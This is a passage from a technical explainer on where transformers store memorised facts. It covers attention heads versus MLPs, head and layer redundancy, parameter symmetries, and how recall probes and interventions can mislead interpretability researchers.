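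A sequence counted as memorised if the model predicted at least 90% of its bits correctly. This is stricter than it sounds, because the model can't recall a sequence until its first bits have identified it. Identifying one of 100,000 sequences can take 17 bits, and the model can predict only about half of those correctly, by chance. By this measure, the models stored about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, and capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

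After 40,000 training steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones and trained for another 40,000 steps. The final model had learned many of the new sequences and forgotten the old ones. In the final one-layer model, they then restored the MLP weights from just before the switch but kept the newer attention weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance.

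The old MLP must therefore have held information about the old sequences, but a better-than-chance result doesn't show how much. The newer attention weights may have sent the MLP slightly different inputs from the ones it had learned to recognise, or the old attention weights may have held part of the data. Testing the opposite hybrid, with the old attention weights and the newer MLP, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

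### What the attention heads contribute

Nguyen and colleagues propose that attention identifies the sequence and the MLP stores its contents. They ran trained one-layer models on 1,000 sequences outside the training data and fitted linear classifiers to recognise each sequence from the model's hidden vectors. Classifiers using the attention layer's output were right more than 80% of the time from early in training. Those using the MLP's output stayed well below 50% and got worse as training went on, presumably because the MLP only has to output the next bit.

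The attention patterns suggest how the heads do this. Many heads attended to the same few positions no matter how much of the sequence the model had already read. Suppose a head always attends to positions 5 and 12. After position 12, it sends the MLP the same information at every position. The MLP can then recognise the sequence by nearly the same key at all of these positions, instead of learning a separate key for each.

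These heads are useful for any sequence. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by saving copies of a model at regular intervals during training. They froze each copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on new sequences, for at most 1,000 steps. A copy learned the new sequences better if its attention output had made it easier for the classifiers to tell sequences apart. When they kept the attention weights at zero throughout training, models failed to learn even the original sequences.

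### Why practice makes memorisation faster

After the switch to new data, accuracy immediately fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The models memorised sequences of the same rank after fewer presentations than before. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once. Nguyen and colleagues call this effect meta-memorisation.

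The same effect is visible without a switch. A sequence needed a number of presentations roughly proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, where $k$ is its rank and $\alpha$ was about 0.7 for 12-layer models and 0.85 for one-layer models. A sequence ten times rarer therefore needed about five times fewer presentations in the 12-layer models and about seven times fewer in the one-layer models. Rare sequences reach the threshold later in training, when the model has had more practice.

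We can use this to estimate how quickly the model improves. Assume that a presentation at training step $t$ stores an amount of information proportional to $t^\beta$. By step $t$, the model has seen the sequence of rank $k$ a number of times proportional to $t/k$. If it memorises the sequence at step $\tau$, then $\tau/k$ is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, so $\tau$ is proportional to $k^{1-\alpha}$. The information stored about the sequence by then is proportional to $\tau^{\beta+1}/k$, and it has to be the same for every sequence, since all of them have 100 bits. This gives

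$$(\beta + 1)(1 - \alpha) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha} .$$

For the 12-layer models, $\beta$ is about 2.3, so a model stores about five times as much from a presentation when it has been training for twice as long. For one-layer models, $\beta$ is about 5.7, but this is less certain because a small error in $\alpha$ changes it a lot. The exponents were about the same for small and large models, but the larger ones kept improving for longer.

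The explanation is the division of labour between the attention heads and the MLP. At first, the model has to learn both how to identify sequences and what each one contains. Later, the attention heads can already produce a usable key for a new sequence, so training only has to link that key to the right bits in the MLP. Larger models may learn faster because more heads can pass on more information about the sequence.

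Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea in a simplified model, where a few attention heads produce a short key and a modern Hopfield network stores the sequences directly. They trained the heads to retrieve the right sequence and then froze them. The model was about as accurate on new sequences as on those used in training. Training can only improve the keys in this model, because the Hopfield network stores sequences without training. In the transformers, better attention accounts for only part of the effect, and the MLP may also become better at storing new data.

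### Whether the two findings conflict

In one experiment, the MLP worked with new facts after the embeddings changed. In the other, an old MLP brought back old data. These results are compatible because the two models could store information in different places.

Ravfogel and colleagues gave each of the 4,096 subjects its own row in the embedding table, so training could store Ada's answers directly in her row. The bit sequences have only two symbols, so their table has only two rows. The embedding of "1" is the same vector in all 100,000 sequences, so it can't contain the next bit of any particular one. The model has 16 heads of 64 dimensions, so the two rows contain 2,048 numbers, which is also far too few to store 10 million bits of data. The vectors for the 100 positions add 102,400 numbers, which is still too few. The attention and MLP weights therefore have to hold nearly everything.

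An experiment by Garcia and colleagues used many entities but froze their embeddings. They trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about books and their authors, around a fixed MLP that already stored each book's author. As in the test by Dugan and colleagues, replacing the MLP changed the transformer's answers without retraining. When the new MLP changed 10% of the authors, the transformer scored 0.999 out of 1. The score measured whether it gave the new authors, whether it still did so in reworded sentences, and whether its other answers stayed the same.

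| Experiment | Embeddings | What was replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | learned, one per subject | the subjects' embeddings | the old MLP gives many of the new answers |
| Garcia and colleagues | frozen, one per book | the MLP | the model gives the new answers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | two symbols | the newer MLP, by an older one | the model partly recalls the old data |

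The experiment with books was designed so that the MLP held the facts. Garcia and colleagues point out that a transformer trained around a fixed MLP can reach high accuracy by storing the facts in its attention weights, without using the MLP. To prevent this, they removed the connection that carries information past the attention layer and fixed the value and output matrices so that the head could only copy its input. Freezing the embeddings alone doesn't ensure that the MLP stores the facts, which fits the earlier result that attention and MLP parameters can partly replace each other.

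### Calling an MLP a key-value store

Researchers often call an MLP a key-value store because each of its neurons matches a pattern and adds a vector. The selector in Ada's example has this form too, but its weights respond only to the relation's number, and the answer comes from the vector it receives. The selector would return the right answer for every pair of subject and relation, just as a lookup table would.

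A recall probe on an MLP therefore has to use keys that don't already contain the answers. Random frozen embeddings meet this condition, but learned ones may not. With learned embeddings, we can first check whether a linear readout can recover the answers from the MLP's input. If it can, we can change the input and see whether the MLP's output changes accordingly, as in the interventions above. A model can also store some facts in its embeddings and others in its MLP.

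Real names often consist of several words, so a person may not have a single embedding of their own. Ravfogel and colleagues trained another one-layer transformer from scratch on about 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with one token per word. It answered correctly 99.4% of the time. Linear readouts recovered 71% of the answers from the embeddings of the words in a name, but only 52% from the vectors after the layer. In a similar experiment where each entity had a single token, the readouts recovered over 97%.

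The model could get some of these answers from general patterns, since a first name often suggests a person's gender or language. Still, the embeddings held much of the information even though the model had an MLP that could have stored it. In a deeper model, early layers could combine the words of a name into one vector that contains the answers, and a later MLP could then select the relevant one. The facts would then be in the weights of the early layers, and the later MLP would only appear to store them.

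## Why do more attention heads make the memory harder to identify?

Attention layers usually have several heads, which let a layer store more but also allow more than one head to perform the same function. Bietti and colleagues saw this when they trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on their bigram task. One head in the first layer did most of the attending to the previous character, but the heads in the second layer shared the induction head's role of copying the trigger's successor.

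Bietti and colleagues conclude that this redundancy makes it harder to tell which head or weight has learned an association than it is in their single-head model. They also warn that the same mechanism may appear in different heads when training is repeated. Their evidence for the four-head model consists of attention maps, which show where each head attends but not what it copies, so we can't tell from them how the second-layer heads divide up the pairs that the single-head model stores in $O$.

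### Two heads with one memory

Let $W_h$ be the output-value matrix of head $h$, and let $\bar{x}_h$ be the average of the vectors it attends to, weighted by its attention. The layer adds

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h \bar{x}_h$$

to the residual stream. If two heads attend to the same positions with the same weights, they have the same average $\bar{x}$, and together they add $(W_1 + W_2)\,\bar{x}$. The output then depends only on the sum $W = W_1 + W_2$. We can pick any matrix $A$, set $W_1 = A$ and $W_2 = W - A$, and get the same model, as long as neither matrix has a rank above $d_h$.

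Suppose $d = 64$ and $W$ stores 64 pairs with orthonormal keys and values. Head 1 could store 32 of the pairs and head 2 the other 32. When we look up a key that head 1 doesn't store, every candidate scores zero, so the head is right only by luck. A recall probe therefore measures an accuracy of about 0.5 for each head, but 1 for the sum of their matrices.

If each head has all 64 dimensions, the same $W$ allows very different results:

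| Matrices of the two heads | Recall, head 1 | Recall, head 2 | Recall, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| half of the pairs in each | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 1 |
| $W/2$ and $W/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $W$ and zero | 1 | chance | 1 |
| $W/2 + E$ and $W/2 - E$, with $E$ large and random | near chance | near chance | 1 |

Chance is $1/64$, about 0.016. In the last row, neither head appears to store anything, because the random part of each hides the pairs, but the two random parts cancel when the heads are added. All four versions of the layer give the same output for every input, so no test of the model's answers could tell them apart.

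### What limited rank rules out

Heads normally have far fewer than $d$ dimensions. If each of the two heads has $d/2$ dimensions and $W$ has full rank, $W/2$ no longer fits into one head. Many other splits still work, though. Take a projector $Q$, which is a matrix that keeps one part of a vector and removes the rest, so that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Then

$$W = WQ + W(I - Q),$$

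and if $Q$ has rank $d/2$, each term fits into one head. Every possible split has this form when $W$ is invertible. The ranks of $W^{-1}A$ and $I - W^{-1}A$ have to add up to exactly $d$, and this is true only of projectors. For $d = 64$, we need $2 \times 32 \times 32 = 2{,}048$ numbers to specify one of these projectors, so limited rank leaves a lot of freedom.

We can see the consequences in two dimensions, with one dimension per head. Let the key for France be $(1, 0)$ and the key for Italy $(0, 1)$, and let $W$ map them to orthonormal vectors for Paris and Rome. If $Q$ keeps the first coordinate, head 1 stores France and head 2 stores Italy. But $Q$ could also project onto the diagonal:

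$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The heads then give these scores:

| | France: Paris | France: Rome | Italy: Paris | Italy: Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split, head 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First split, head 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagonal split, head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagonal split, head 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum, either split | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

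In the diagonal split, head 1 raises both capitals equally whatever the country, much like the relation heads found in larger models. Head 2 alone gives the correct capital for both countries. If we remove head 1, the model can no longer recall the capital of France under the first split, but it still recalls both capitals under the diagonal one. Removing the same head can therefore have different effects in two models that behave identically, depending on how the weights are divided between the heads.

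Training may favour some splits over others. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, works against large random parts that cancel. But it doesn't favour either of the two splits in this example, because the smallest weights that produce each one have the same total size.

### Heads that attend to different positions

Two heads can trade pairs freely only if they attend to the same positions. Suppose we add a matrix $\Delta$ to $W_1$ and subtract it from $W_2$. The output changes by

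$$\Delta\,(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2),$$

so the model stays the same only if $\Delta$ maps this difference to zero for every prompt. Each prompt on which the heads attend differently can rule out more choices of $\Delta$. If head 1 always attends to the subject and head 2 always attends to the relation, head 1 can't take over what head 2 stores about "capital", because it never reads that word.

Even these two heads can exchange a constant. Attention weights add up to one, so if we change $W_1$ to add the same vector $c$ for every token, head 1 adds $c$ to every output. We can cancel this by changing $W_2$ to subtract $c$ for every token, provided the token embeddings are linearly independent. If $c$ points strongly towards Paris, a recall probe on head 1 would return Paris for every country, although the model's answers haven't changed. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter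 Identification Mechanism*, notes a related redundancy in the bias of the value matrix, a constant vector that some models add to every value. A single output bias has the same effect as a separate value bias for each head.

The key-query matrices of different heads can't trade pairs in this way, because each head has its own softmax. But training can also arrive at solutions that aren't exactly equivalent. In the bigram task, one second-layer head could respond to half of the triggers and another head to the rest. Dividing the triggers differently would change the outputs slightly but might be just as accurate. So there are probably many more ways to divide the task among heads than to rewrite a given model exactly.

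### Different weights inside the same head

The weights of a single head aren't unique either. A head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices only through the product $W_{\text{key}}^\top W_{\text{query}}$. We can take any invertible matrix $S$ with $d_h$ rows and columns and make the replacements

$$W_{\text{query}} \to S\,W_{\text{query}}, \qquad W_{\text{key}} \to (S^{-1})^\top W_{\text{key}},$$

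and the product stays the same. For example, we could multiply all the queries by 10 and divide all the keys by 10. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give this as the basic parameter symmetry of attention. The value and output matrices have the same symmetry, since only $W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{value}}$ affects the result. Changing the order of the heads doesn't affect the sum either.

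*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) proposes working directly with the two products, because changes inside a head don't affect them. Bietti and colleagues replaced the query and key matrices with a single trained matrix in their simplified model for a similar reason.

A construction by Bietti and colleagues shows why the separate matrices are hard to read. They start from random matrices $U_0$ and $V_0$ and store the pairs in both factors:

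$$W_{\text{out}} = U_0 + \sum_i v_i (V_0 u_i)^\top, \qquad W_{\text{value}} = V_0 + \sum_i (U_0^\top v_i)\, u_i^\top .$$

Here, $V_0 u_i$ is a random code for key $i$, and $U_0^\top v_i$ is a random code for its value. The product of the two matrices maps each key to its value by two routes. In the first, $V_0$ turns the key into its code, which the stored part of $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to the value. In the second, the stored part of $W_{\text{value}}$ maps the key to the code for its value, which $U_0$ turns back into roughly the value. The other terms are small if $d$ and $d_h$ are large enough. Apart from a constant factor, the product is the usual sum of outer products, but neither matrix alone pairs a key directly with its value. A single gradient step on each factor gives matrices of a similar form, so this is a plausible description of trained heads.

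The symmetries also make it harder to compare stages of training. The gradient never points in a direction that leaves the product unchanged, but Morrow notes that optimisers with momentum can move the weights along such directions. The query and key matrices can therefore differ between two saved copies of a model even when the head behaves the same way in both.

### What the sum of the heads leaves out

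An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the total doesn't show which head contributed what. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) analyses this loss of information. The MLP that follows receives only the combined vector, so it can't treat the same contribution differently depending on which head it came from.

For example, suppose head 1 can only write along $(1, 0)$, head 2 can only write along $(1, 1)$, and their outputs add up to $(3, 2)$. If we know these directions, we can work out that head 1 contributed $(1, 0)$ and head 2 contributed $(2, 2)$. If we know only the sum, the heads could just as well have contributed $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$.

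According to Cirrincione's theorem, no linear map can recover one head's contribution from the sum. Taken literally, this is too strong for the standard design with $Hd_h = d$, where, as Cirrincione notes in a remark, the map from all the head outputs to their sum is generally invertible. Someone who knows the output matrices can therefore undo it, as in the example, although the sum itself doesn't show which part came from which head. Recovery is harder for the MLP than this calculation suggests, because its input also includes the residual stream from before the attention layer, which adds unknowns.

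BERT, a 2018 Google model, has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. Cirrincione calculates that recovering one head's contribution leaves 704 numbers per token ambiguous, which is the combined dimension of the other 11 heads. The proposed remedy multiplies each head's contribution by a factor that depends on the token and its position. This would only partly solve the problem, and Cirrincione leaves open whether it improves performance.

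Researchers can solve this more easily by recording the heads' separate contributions before the layer adds them up. They should also record the attention weights, because a head's output doesn't determine those weights if the sequence is longer than $d_h$, as *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed.

| Source of the difficulty | If we study the product matrices | If we record each head's contribution |
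|---|---|---|
| invertible changes inside a head | disappears | disappears |
| different order of the heads | we have to match heads between models | we have to match heads between models |
| several heads share the same pairs | remains | remains |
| the layer adds up the contributions | we also need the attention weights | disappears |

The heads are still redundant in both cases. Recording the heads shows how one trained model divides the pairs, but another model with the same outputs may divide them differently.

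### Fewer undetermined parameters

Morrow reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, which is that having more heads makes a layer's parameters more identifiable. The argument counts how many parameters the symmetry inside each head leaves undetermined. A head's query and key matrices have $2dd_h$ parameters, and the matrix $S$ that we can insert between them has $d_h^2$ freely chosen numbers. The undetermined share is therefore

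$$\frac{d_h^2}{2dd_h} = \frac{d_h}{2d} = \frac{1}{2H}, \qquad \text{if } d_h = \frac{d}{H} .$$

With $d = 64$, the query and key matrices of all heads together have $2 \times 64 \times 64 = 8{,}192$ parameters, however many heads there are. The number left undetermined falls as the heads get smaller:

| Heads | Dimensions per head | Undetermined parameters, out of 8,192 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
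| 1 | 64 | 4,096 | 50% |
| 2 | 32 | 2,048 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 8 | 512 | 6.3% |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 0.8% |

With one head, half of the parameters are undetermined because 8,192 numbers go into a product with only 4,096 entries. With four heads, there are four products, and each affects the attention of its own head. The same calculation applies to the value and output matrices, so the undetermined share for the whole attention layer is also $1/(2H)$. For small GPT-2, which has 12 heads, it is about 4%.

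Other design choices further reduce the number of undetermined parameters. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the matrix $S$ has to be compatible with all of these rotations. According to Morrow, this reduces the freedom in the query and key matrices from $d_h^2$ numbers per head to $d_h$. With four heads and $d = 64$, only 64 of the 8,192 parameters would be undetermined instead of 1,024. Grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values, also reduces it, because a change to the shared matrices has to work for every head in the group.

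Morrow notes that heads with a single dimension waste the fewest parameters but are also the least expressive, because each can compute only very simple attention patterns. A layer therefore shouldn't necessarily have as many heads as possible.

### Why both claims can be true

Morrow's calculation is about parameters, while the warning by Bietti and colleagues is about the roles of heads. Even if a model's outputs determined nearly all of its parameters, we would not know before training which head would store the capitals. It could be head 1 after one training run and head 3 after another. Four heads can be put in 24 different orders without changing what the layer computes, but this doesn't affect Morrow's count, because reordering leaves no parameter free to vary continuously.

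The count also includes only the symmetries that every attention layer has, but heads that attend to the same positions have more. The value and output matrices of four heads with $d = 64$ again have 8,192 parameters. If all four heads have the same attention pattern, the model's output depends only on the sum of their output-value matrices, which has 4,096 entries. This leaves 4,096 parameters undetermined, as many as with a single head, so having several heads no longer gives an advantage for these matrices.

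Identifying the parameters also requires more information than a training task provides. Two ways of dividing the pairs among the heads might give the same answers on every training prompt but different outputs on unusual prompts. Training then does little to favour either, even though a researcher who could test every input could tell them apart.

### Testing heads together

If several heads attend to the same positions, we can add up their output-value matrices and run the recall probe on the sum. The resulting score doesn't depend on how the heads have divided the pairs. In the first table above, it would be 1 in every row, while the scores for single heads range from chance to 1.

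Heads rarely have exactly the same attention patterns, so we may need to weight them. If head $h$ gives a position the attention weight $a_h$, the vector $x$ at that position contributes

$$\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_h W_h\Big)\, x$$

to the output. We can therefore probe the matrix in brackets, using the weights from prompts in which the model has to recall the pair. Suppose two heads attend to "France" with weights of 0.9 and 0.01. If the second head stores the right capital, it would pass a recall probe on its own, but in these prompts it would have almost no effect on the answer. The weights vary between prompts, so a matrix that works for one type of question may not work for another.

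Bietti and colleagues recommend finding out which heads the model relies on through interventions such as causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the answer passes through a given component. They didn't try these methods on their four-head model. Changing only one head at a time can give misleading results. Suppose two heads each hold $W/2$ and nothing else affects the answer. If we remove either head, the other still ranks every right answer first, so neither appears to matter. We have to remove both to see that the model needs at least one of them.

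| How two heads store the pairs | Accuracy without head 1 | Accuracy without head 2 | Accuracy without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| half of the pairs in each | about 50% | about 50% | chance |
| $W/2$ in each | 100% | 100% | chance |
| all pairs in head 1 | chance | 100% | chance |

It is usually better to replace a head's output with its average over many prompts than with zero. The average includes any constant that one head adds and another subtracts, so the constant doesn't affect the result.

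Removing whole heads can also affect tasks that have nothing to do with the pair we are testing. A narrower option is to remove a single key $u_i$, with length one, from all the heads at once:

$$W_h' = W_h\,(I - u_i u_i^\top) \qquad \text{for every head } h .$$

The heads then return zero for this key, so any right answer must come from elsewhere, as in the test on a single matrix.

Testing every combination of heads quickly requires a lot of compute. A layer with 12 heads has 66 pairs and 4,095 possible groups, including single heads. It makes sense to start with heads that attend to the same positions when the model has to recall the fact, since these can most easily replace each other.

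## Why do more layers make the memory harder to interpret?

Heads in the same layer work side by side, but layers work in sequence, so each layer reads a vector that earlier layers have already changed. Suppose a model has two layers, each consisting of a single matrix. The first layer turns the input $x$ into $x + W_1 x$, and the second adds $W_2$ times this result. The output is

$$x + W_1 x + W_2 x + W_2 W_1 x .$$

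If the stored values are orthogonal to all the keys, both matrices map every value to zero, so the last term is zero. Only the sum $W_1 + W_2$ then matters, so we can move pairs between the layers as freely as between two heads that attend to the same positions.

The last term matters when one association builds on another. Suppose $W_1$ stores the pair France and Paris, and $W_2$ stores the pair Paris and Seine. For the input "France", the output contains both Paris and the Seine. If we move the first pair to $W_2$, the output still contains Paris but not the Seine, because no later layer receives "Paris" as input. Such chains restrict how a model can divide its pairs between layers.

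Linear layers allow other exchanges too. Let $T = (I + W_2)(I + W_1)$ be the map from input to output. We can pick almost any matrix as $W_1$, even a random one, and get the same $T$ by setting

$$W_2 = T\,(I + W_1)^{-1} - I .$$

In a real transformer, the softmax and the nonlinear MLPs rule out most of these exact exchanges. But the number of possible routes from input to output grows quickly with depth. Two linear layers give four routes, and $L$ layers give $2^L$. The 24 attention and MLP blocks of small GPT-2 would give about 16.8 million if they were all linear. Bietti and colleagues therefore expect extra layers to cause the same problem as extra heads, because a mechanism could appear in different layers when training is repeated.

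### Keys that an earlier layer has changed

A recall probe needs the key in the form in which it reaches the matrix. Suppose the first layer swaps the keys for France and Italy, and the second layer stores

$$W_2 = v_{\text{Paris}}\, u_{\text{Italy}}^\top + v_{\text{Rome}}\, u_{\text{France}}^\top .$$

The model gets both capitals right because "France" reaches the second layer as $u_{\text{Italy}}$. A probe that feeds the original embeddings to $W_2$ gets both wrong, so it gives a perfect memory a recall score of 0.

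The recall probes for the bigram task already allowed for this by using the first layer's labels as keys for the second layer. Bietti and colleagues knew these labels in advance because they had frozen the matrix that produces them.

In the version with trained embeddings and an MLP, the keys changed during training, so the researchers calculated the recall scores with the current embeddings. The probes still worked, but the model had only two layers, and the researchers knew from the task which pairs to look for.

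Using the changed keys can cause the opposite error. If an early layer has already written the answers about a subject into that subject's vector, a later MLP that only selects one of them would get a perfect score.

### A selector spread over several layers

Even selecting the answer can take several layers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes an attention-only version with two heads per layer. The subject's embedding again contains its answers for all relations, and the first layer copies them to the relation's position. Each later layer checks one binary digit of the relation's number and deletes the answers for relations that differ in that digit. With 16 relations, four later layers reduce the answers from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, so the model needs five layers in total.

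If we removed any one of the four deleting layers, two answers would remain for every subject, and the model would have no way to select the correct one. These layers' weights would be the same for any other set of facts, so this result would not show that each layer holds part of every fact.

### The mother of the wife of x

Depth makes a larger difference when a question combines several facts. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of Ben?", a model could first find Ben's wife, Ada, and then Ada's mother. It could instead have the answer stored under "Ben" and never represent Ada.

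Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a transformer with $k$ layers can answer questions with $k$ steps in either way. Every answer is itself one of the $S$ subjects and, as before, no two subjects share an answer for the same relation. (Mothers break this rule, but it makes the counting simpler.)

One construction puts a lookup table in each layer:

1. An attention head fetches the relation for the current step.
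2. The MLP has one neuron for each pair of a subject and a relation. The only active neuron is the one for the current pair, such as Ben and "wife".
3. The output of the MLP replaces the current subject with the answer, here Ada.
4. The next layer does the same with Ada and "mother".

Each MLP has a width of order $SR$, while the embedding dimension only has to grow with $k$, $\log S$ and $\log R$. Since any relation can come up at any step, every layer needs the complete table, and the model stores each fact $k$ times. (In the proof, the subject's position reads relations that come after it. A language model that reads from left to right would have to do this work at the end of the prompt.)

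The other construction puts a tree of answers in each subject's embedding. With two steps and just two relations, mother and spouse, Ben's embedding contains his mother's mother, his mother's spouse, his spouse's mother and his spouse's spouse, who is Ben. The first layer keeps the two answers that begin with his spouse, and the second keeps only his spouse's mother. Ada has no separate entry because the tree contains only final answers. In general the tree has $R^k$ answers, so the embedding dimension and the MLP width are of order $R^k \log S$.

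Both models give the same answers, but correcting a fact requires different changes in each. Suppose there are 10 relations and two steps, and we learn that Ada's mother is a different woman. With lookup tables, we have to correct one entry in each of the two layers. If we correct only the first layer, the model gets the spouse of Ada's mother right but still names the wrong woman as the mother of Ben's wife. With trees, the same fact affects 20 stored answers, spread over the embeddings of up to 11 subjects.

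### How much has to be stored

Both constructions require substantial resources, and a lower bound in the same paper partly explains why. The bound applies to transformers of any depth that answer every question correctly without writing out intermediate steps, and its proof counts bits in two ways.

Different sets of facts nearly always give different answers to the $k$-step questions, so the embeddings and other weights together need enough bits to distinguish these sets. This is close to the number of bits in the facts. If the embeddings are small, most of this information has to be in the attention and MLP weights.

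The other count concerns individual subjects. We pick subjects whose chains of relations never meet, so their final answers can be chosen independently. Each subject has $R^k$ final answers. If a subject's embedding is too small to hold them all, the attention and MLP weights must store the rest. The bound on these weights disappears only when an embedding can hold the whole tree.

Between these extremes, the bound is weak. For a million subjects, 10 relations and two steps, with 200 bits in each embedding (just enough for the subject's 10 direct answers), the theorem requires about 83,000 bits in the attention and MLP weights, or some 5,200 parameters at 16 bits each. The lookup construction would use 10 million neurons in each layer. With fewer than 20,000 subjects, the count for individual subjects gives no bound. Ravfogel and colleagues expect the true requirement to be higher than the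 bound but leave the question open.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

If the model may write "Ada" before it gives the final answer, one layer is enough for any number of steps. Each subject's embedding then only has to contain its $R$ direct answers. Once the "Ada" token is part of the input, the model reads her embedding from the table and selects her mother as it would for a one-step question. The embedding dimension is of order $R \log S + k$, and the model stores each fact only once, but it has to generate a token for every step.

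With 10,000 subjects and 10 relations, the formulas in the proofs give:

| Steps | Lookup tables: dimension | Lookup tables: neurons per layer | Answer trees: dimension | Written steps: dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | about 100,000 | 1,407 | 164 |
| 3 | 26 | about 100,000 | 14,008 | 166 |
| 4 | 27 | about 100,000 | 140,009 | 168 |

To test whether written steps help training, Ravfogel and colleagues trained models with $d = 256$ on 2,048 subjects, 2 to 16 relations and up to four steps. With written steps and learned embeddings, accuracy was nearly perfect in every setting. In the main results, the prompt contained the correct intermediate answers, but accuracy was almost the same in the settings where the model had to generate them itself. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps or relations increased.

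With frozen embeddings, the models failed in nearly every setting, even when they could write out the steps. The problem is probably training more than capacity, because a model with frozen embeddings and the same dimension recalled about 36,000 facts in the earlier experiment with single-step questions, and this experiment had at most 32,768.

All these models had only one layer, so they could not use a separate lookup table for each step. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a deeper model would learn lookup tables, answer trees or a mixture.

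### Different attention patterns for the same task

Experiments with brackets give better evidence that training can produce very different solutions. The task is simple enough for a theorem about which attention patterns work, though it isn't factual recall. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied sequences of brackets such as "[()]", where every bracket has to close in the right order. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to use the type of the last bracket still open. The obvious method is to attend to that bracket, and earlier research had found attention heads that did so.

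Their main theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth. Under some technical conditions, such a model can make the best possible predictions for sequences of any length only if matching brackets cancel. Each closing bracket has to subtract whatever its opening bracket adds to the output of the second attention layer.

The proof involves inserting the same matching pair into a sequence thousands of times. The right prediction stays the same, but if the pair didn't cancel exactly, its contribution would grow until it outweighed everything else.

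This condition puts few constraints on the attention pattern. Even a head that attends equally to all positions can solve the task. In the sequence "([]", the contributions of "[" and "]" cancel, so only "(" remains and the MLP can predict ")". Models with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy. Their attention maps contain no information about which bracket is still open, although the models clearly use that information.

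To see which patterns ordinary training produces, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted at least 97% of the closing brackets correctly, but most did not attend mainly to the last open bracket. The researchers then measured how much the second layer's attention differed between 40 random starting points, using the sum of squared differences on a sequence of 16 brackets:

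| Models | Average difference in attention |
|---|---|
| ordinary, with position vectors | 2.20 |
| ordinary, without position vectors | 2.27 |
| first layer passes on only type and depth | 0.24 |
| random attention patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

The ordinary models differed from each other almost as much as random patterns do. But the models with the restricted first layer were much more alike, even though the theorem allows them many different patterns. So even when many solutions exist, training may not find them all. Changing the learning rate or the form of the first layer's output still led to different patterns.

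On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, the models made many more mistakes, and those in which matching brackets cancelled better tended to be more accurate. Adding a training penalty that encouraged this cancellation improved their accuracy. Tests on unusual inputs can therefore separate some solutions that look equally good on the training data.

### What one matrix can tell us

Wen and colleagues also proved a theorem about inspecting a single weight matrix. If a transformer with random weights is large enough, just setting some of those weights to zero can almost certainly make it closely approximate any given smaller transformer. They can even produce two models that compute different functions but have the same weights in one matrix of our choice.

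This works because the large model has four times as many layers as the small one and needs only half of them. The spare layers pass on their input almost unchanged, and the matrix we inspect may be in one of them. Ordinary training doesn't produce models in this way, so we can't infer from the theorem how often inspecting a matrix would mislead us.

Recall probes also examine one matrix at a time, but they test only whether it holds certain pairs, not what the whole model computes.

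### More than one explanation can pass the tests

Interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations to one either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with MLPs small enough for the team to check every candidate explanation. One MLP had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

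There are several ways to compute this function. One is to check whether at least one input is true and then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and return true if either holds. When both inputs are true, both intermediate results are true in the first method and false in the second.

Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity could represent these intermediate results. They ran the network on one input, replaced the chosen neurons' activity with their activity on another input, and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used the proposed method. Two different methods passed this test perfectly in the same network, and each passed it in several places.

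They also worked in the other direction, starting with parts of the network that could compute the function by themselves. They found many such parts, and each had several consistent interpretations of what its neurons do.

Two true-or-false inputs allow only four combinations, so several explanations can easily fit. With thousands of random facts, a coincidental fit is less likely, but more than one explanation can still work. Suppose we take the vectors after the first layer for the question about Cleo's wife's mother and insert them into the model while it answers the question about Ben's wife's mother. If the model uses lookup tables, we have replaced Ada with Cleo's wife, and if it uses answer trees, we have replaced one set of remaining answers with another. In both cases, the model now names the mother of Cleo's wife.

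We need interventions for which the two explanations predict different results:

| Intervention | Lookup tables | Answer trees |
|---|---|---|
| change the entry for Ada's mother in the second MLP | the answer about Ben changes | there is no such entry |
| change only Ben's stored answer for his wife's mother | there is no such answer | the answer about Ben changes, but the one about Ada stays the same |
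| keep the MLPs and calculate new embeddings for new facts | the model still gives the old answers | the model gives the new answers |

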